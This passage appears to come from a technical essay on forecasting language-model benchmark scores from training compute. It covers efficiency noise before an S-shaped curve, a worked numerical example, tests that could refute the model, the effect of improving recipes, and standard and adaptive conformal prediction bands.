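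Two later models come closer to adding noise before the S-shaped curve. *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024) gives each model family its own starting level of skill but assumes that extra parameters and data have the same effect in every family. Cai and colleagues keep this structure and assume that the starting levels follow a normal distribution. These levels enter before the curve, much like η, and their model adds beta-distributed scatter after it.

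### A worked example

Suppose a typical family's score at log-compute z is

score = 1/(1 + exp(−2(z − 24)))

and efficiency adds normal noise η with a standard deviation of 0.3 to z. One standard deviation is then equivalent to doubling the compute. To first order, the standard deviation of the score is 0.3 times the slope of the curve, which is 2 × score × (1 − score). At z = 24 this gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and at z = 26 it gives 0.3 × 0.035 = 0.011.

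| Log-compute | 0.02 quantile | Median | 0.98 quantile | Standard deviation, first order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 4% | 12% | 32% | 6.3 points |
| 24 | 23% | 50% | 77% | 15 points |
| 25 | 68% | 88% | 96% | 6.3 points |
| 26 | 94% | 98% | 99.5% | 1.1 points |

The noise in log-compute has the same spread everywhere, but the variance of the scores changes and their distribution is skewed. The longer tail is above the median at z = 23 and below it at z = 25.

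Suppose the largest observed models are at z = 24. A family at the 98th percentile of efficiency (η = 0.62) scores 77% there. An ordinary family would reach that score at z = 24.62, with about four times the compute. The most efficient families therefore show how ordinary ones will score with more compute, but only about 0.6 orders of magnitude ahead. With 21 families at the largest observed compute, the most efficient would be 0.57 orders of magnitude ahead on average.

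Forecasting across a full tenfold increase in compute is much harder. At z = 24, only a family 3.3 standard deviations above average, or about one in 2,300, would match an ordinary family's score at z = 25. Only one family in 28 million would reach the 0.98 quantile for z = 25 at z = 24. For scores higher than any observed family reaches, the forecast again depends on the assumed form of the curve.

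Engression may not be necessary here. The log-odds of the score equal 2(z − 24) + 2η, a straight line with constant normal noise, so an ordinary regression on log-odds would fit these data correctly and extrapolate at least as well. Engression is more useful when the forecaster does not know which change of scale makes the relationship linear but has enough data to learn it.

### What data would refute the model

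If efficiency is purely a shift in log-compute, the horizontal distance between any two families' curves should be the same at every score. In the fits from Ruan and colleagues, the distance varies because the slopes differ. The main capability measure rose by 0.13 per tenfold increase in compute for the OPT family and by 0.58 for Code Llama. On the fitted lines, a Qwen1.5 model trained with 10^23 FLOPs matched a Llama 2 model trained with 2.6 times the compute, but at 10^24 FLOPs the ratio fell to 1.8.

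*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) found a similar pattern for safety probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. In each of five model families, the probes' error fell with model size along a straight line on logarithmic scales. The slopes differed between families, whereas a pure shift would make the lines parallel. Each doubling of model size multiplied the error by 0.76 in one family and 0.93 in another. The input was model size, so this is indirect evidence about compute.

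Assuming a common slope does not establish that model families share one. Cai and colleagues have data on 285 models from 170 families, fewer than two per family on average, so most families provide little evidence about their own slope.

The distribution of scores offers two further tests:

- The horizontal distance between the median and the 0.98 quantile should be the same at every score. A researcher could check this on existing leaderboard data.
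- Scores should bunch together where the curve is flat. In the worked example, a standard deviation of 5 points at z = 26 would mean that most of the noise comes after the curve. Some always will, because a 100-question test alone adds about 1.4 points at that level.

The noise must also be independent of compute, which is doubtful because the developers with the largest budgets may also have the best recipes. The curve across developers would then be steeper than the curve for any one developer, and a forecaster would overestimate how much a given developer would gain from more compute.

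Engression could also predict too little progress if it extrapolated in a straight line while scores were still accelerating. In the worked example, a line through the medians at z = 22 and z = 23 gives 22% at z = 24, but the true median is 50%.

### Better recipes at the same compute

Even a curve that fits the effect of compute perfectly becomes outdated when recipes improve. For example, on hard mathematics problems, later models repeatedly exceeded the boundary that Zhang and colleagues had fitted to earlier ones. In the worked example, if average efficiency rises by 0.3 in a year, new recipes need half the compute. The median would then rise from 50% to 65% at z = 24, but only from 1.8% to 3.2% at z = 22.

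A uniform gain in efficiency can therefore look like progress confined to larger models, the pattern Zhang and colleagues saw in mathematics. But recipes that help large models more would produce the same pattern.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, the method behind the loss bands in *Practical Scaling Laws*, can guarantee coverage with any curve, even a bad one. To set an upper limit that 98% of new scores should fall below, a forecaster would:

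1. Fit a curve to one set of models.
2. Calculate the errors, meaning score minus prediction, for n other models.
3. Sort the errors and find the one at position 0.98(n + 1), rounded up.
4. Add that error to the curve's prediction for the new model.

The guarantee requires the n past errors and the new one to be exchangeable, which makes the new error equally likely to take any of the n + 1 positions in the sorted list. The new error therefore has at least a 98% chance of being no larger than the chosen error. Reaching 98% requires at least 49 past errors, and a limit at the 0.999 quantile requires at least 999.

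The guarantee is only for average coverage over all new models, and a curve that fits poorly leads to a wide band. Applying the correction to a fitted quantile instead of a central curve lets the band's width vary with compute, but coverage is still not guaranteed at each level of compute.

Exchangeability fails if future models come from better recipes. After the one-year gain in efficiency described above, a limit with 98% coverage for the earlier models would cover only 85% of the new ones at the same compute. More past data would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the limit for the old recipes more precise.

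It also fails beyond the observed range of compute, where errors in the curve can grow. A partial remedy is to give more weight to past models whose compute is typical of future ones. This assumes that the mix of compute levels changes but the distribution of scores at each level does not. Shen and Meinshausen note that the required weights tend to infinity where the density of past data falls to zero. Reweighting therefore cannot support a forecast for a model that uses more compute than all earlier ones.

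### Release date as an input

If recipes improve steadily, a forecaster can include the release date t in the curve:

score = g(z + ct + η)

Here c is the yearly gain in efficiency, measured in log-compute. This version assumes that c is the same every year and at every level of compute. The forecaster is then extrapolating in time as well as compute, and the assumed form again determines the result. In the worked example, raising c from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the median at z = 24 after two years from 77% to 88%.

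The pace is also hard to estimate, because the newest models are often trained with the most compute. If date and compute always rose together, no regression could separate their effects. New models trained with modest compute are therefore especially informative.

The size and date model from Zhang and colleagues is more flexible because it allows a break at a cutoff date. The break describes a change that has already happened, but the model can't predict when the next change will come or how large it will be.

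### Refitting on recent models

A forecaster can discard old data and refit instead of modelling the trend. This assumes that little changes between the fitting period and the forecast period. Zhang and colleagues suggest refitting when too many new models exceed the boundary, which they treat as a sign of a new kind of recipe.

A shorter fitting period reduces the lag but leaves fewer models. Suppose average efficiency rises by 0.3 per year, developers release 400 models per year, and the forecast is for three months after the data ends.

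| Fitting period | Average lag in efficiency | New models above the stated 0.98 quantile | Past models above the fitted quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.23 | About 8% | 8 |
| Three months | 0.11 | About 5% | 2 |

The shorter period gives better coverage, but only two models lie above the fitted quantile, so the fit would be much less stable. Neither version reaches the intended 2%. Large shifts are fairly easy to notice. If the share of models above the limit rose from 2% to 15%, about 20 independent new models would usually be enough to reveal it, while a rise to 4% would take about 390.

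### Adaptive conformal prediction

Adaptive conformal methods adjust the band after every outcome. In the version that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the forecaster starts with a target miss rate α and updates the working rate αₜ as follows:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + s(α − missₜ)

Here missₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the band and 0 otherwise, and s is the step size. With α at 0.02 and s at 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0049, which widens the band. Each outcome inside the band raises the rate by 0.0001, so 49 of them offset one miss.

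The average miss rate approaches α in the long run for any sequence of data, so the method does not need exchangeability. If the working rate starts at 0.02, the average miss rate after T outcomes differs from the target by at most (0.98 + s)/(sT). With s at 0.005, it takes almost 10,000 outcomes for this bound to fall to 2 percentage points. With s at 0.05, it takes about 1,000, but a single miss can then push the working rate below zero. When that happens, the band has to include every possible score until the rate climbs back to zero, which takes about 29 more outcomes.

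The method also requires regular feedback. It works better for a leaderboard that scores new models every week than for a forecast made a year before a frontier model's release, because no outcomes arrive in between to correct the band. The guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the band could miss every model that follows a major advance in recipes and still meet its target over thousands of routine releases.
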